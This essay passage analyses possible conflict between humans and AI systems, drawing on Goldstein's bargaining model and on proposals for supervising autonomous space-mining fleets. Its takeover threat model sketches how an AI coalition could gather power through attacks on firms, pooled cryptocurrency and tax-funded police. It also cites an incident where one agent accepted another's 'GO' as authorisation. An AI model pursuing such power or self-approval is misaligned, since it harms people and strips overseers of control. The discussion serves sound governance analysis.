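If AI systems develop lasting aims that conflict with people's, people could try to make peace worth keeping. The philosopher Simon Goldstein takes this approach in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human abilities. He expects shifts in power and uncertainty about strength to make deals with them fragile. A conflict may also lack natural limits. Countries at war can agree to spare each other's cities, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians for people to spare.

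Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better and capping their growth. He also considers giving AI systems territory, so that they and humans have borders to respect. Another option he considers is letting them take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic AI state. Legal rights could give an AI a stake in the existing order.

Suppose an AI system that turns against people has a 20% chance of seizing resources worth 100, and otherwise ends up with nothing. If it owns nothing to begin with, it gains 20 on average by trying. If it owns property worth 30 that courts protect, it does better to keep the peace. But it can also use that property to buy computers and allies. If these raise its chance of success to 40%, the average value of conflict rises from 20 to 40, which is more than the 30 it would keep by staying at peace.

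Goldstein himself describes how AI systems could build up this kind of power. They might begin by striking at companies that employ AI workers, pooling money in digital currencies, and paying for research that makes AI more capable. Later they could collect taxes to fund police forces that protect them. He is replying to people who doubt that AI systems could act together, but his account is also a good reason to worry that rights would strengthen an AI coalition. Voting rights raise a further problem, because if every instance had a vote, whoever could rent the most computers could win an election.

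Goldstein thinks refusing AI systems all rights is also dangerous, because enslaved systems would have a powerful incentive to start a civil war. A narrower deal might avoid both problems. For example, a trustee could hold money for a purpose the AI values and pay out a little each year, as long as auditors found no breach. The AI would have something to lose but could not spend the money on weapons. However, it would have to trust people to keep paying after they no longer needed its help. The deal would also give no incentive to an agent that cares only about a task that will end within hours.

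### Supervising a distant fleet

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already makes each member state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. The appropriate state must give companies' activities "authorization and continuing supervision", so a licence at launch is not enough. The article makes no exception for decisions made by software, but it doesn't specify how often the state must check or how quickly it must be able to intervene.

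A state that licensed a company to mine ice with an autonomous fleet could use the licence to limit which craters the fleet may use, how much ice it may take and how many machines it may build. The agents would decide everything within those limits without consulting Earth, but they would have to ask before building a larger plant. The drawback is that they might have to leave a rich deposit untouched while they waited for an answer.

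The mandate could also expire unless people renewed it. The fleet would then stop even if communications failed and an order to stop couldn't reach it. Each renewal might allow a fleet on Mars to work for 60 days, with Earth sending a new one every 20 days. The fleet could then miss two renewals in a row without stopping, which would cover the roughly two weeks every 26 months when the Sun disrupts radio contact. Expiry should halt mining and expansion but not an oxygen plant that people depend on.

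Expiry dates give the state much less control over a fleet at another star. Suppose the state takes a month to review each report, and the fleet's industry doubles every year. On the Moon or Mars, the fleet grows by about 6% between sending a report and receiving the answer. At Proxima Centauri, the signals' round trip adds 8.5 years, and the fleet grows to about 380 times its original size. The fleet's mandate would need a fixed limit on the number of machines that applies without any message from Earth, and the state would have to make most of its decisions before launch.

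People should keep for themselves the decisions that are hardest to undo, such as whether a fleet may replace its own AI model, build self-copying machines or make a binding agreement with another fleet. Agreements between fleets need particular care because two states could each supervise their own fleet without either examining what the fleets do together. Requiring both states to approve these agreements would ensure that both examine this joint activity, but it would slow cooperation.

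Emergencies need an exception, since a leaking fuel tank cannot wait for human approval. The agents could act first and report afterwards, but only to prevent immediate damage. A person would have to approve anything else. In the July attack, one agent accepted another's "GO" as authorisation, and a fleet whose agents did the same could approve its own expansion.

The state also needs a way to enforce the mandate. It could require the company to withhold spare parts, but this would work only until the fleet could make its own.

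For colonies beyond human control, the think tank Forethought proposes sending a "nightwatchman" with every probe. Import AI describes it as a superintelligent AI that stays more powerful than anything else in the colony and enforces a few rules, such as respecting property and not creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it, and could enforce trade agreements between colonies. But it would amount to a permanent government that nobody could vote out, and the colonists would answer only to rules that people had written before the first launch. If every nightwatchman were the same, one flaw could also make them all fail.
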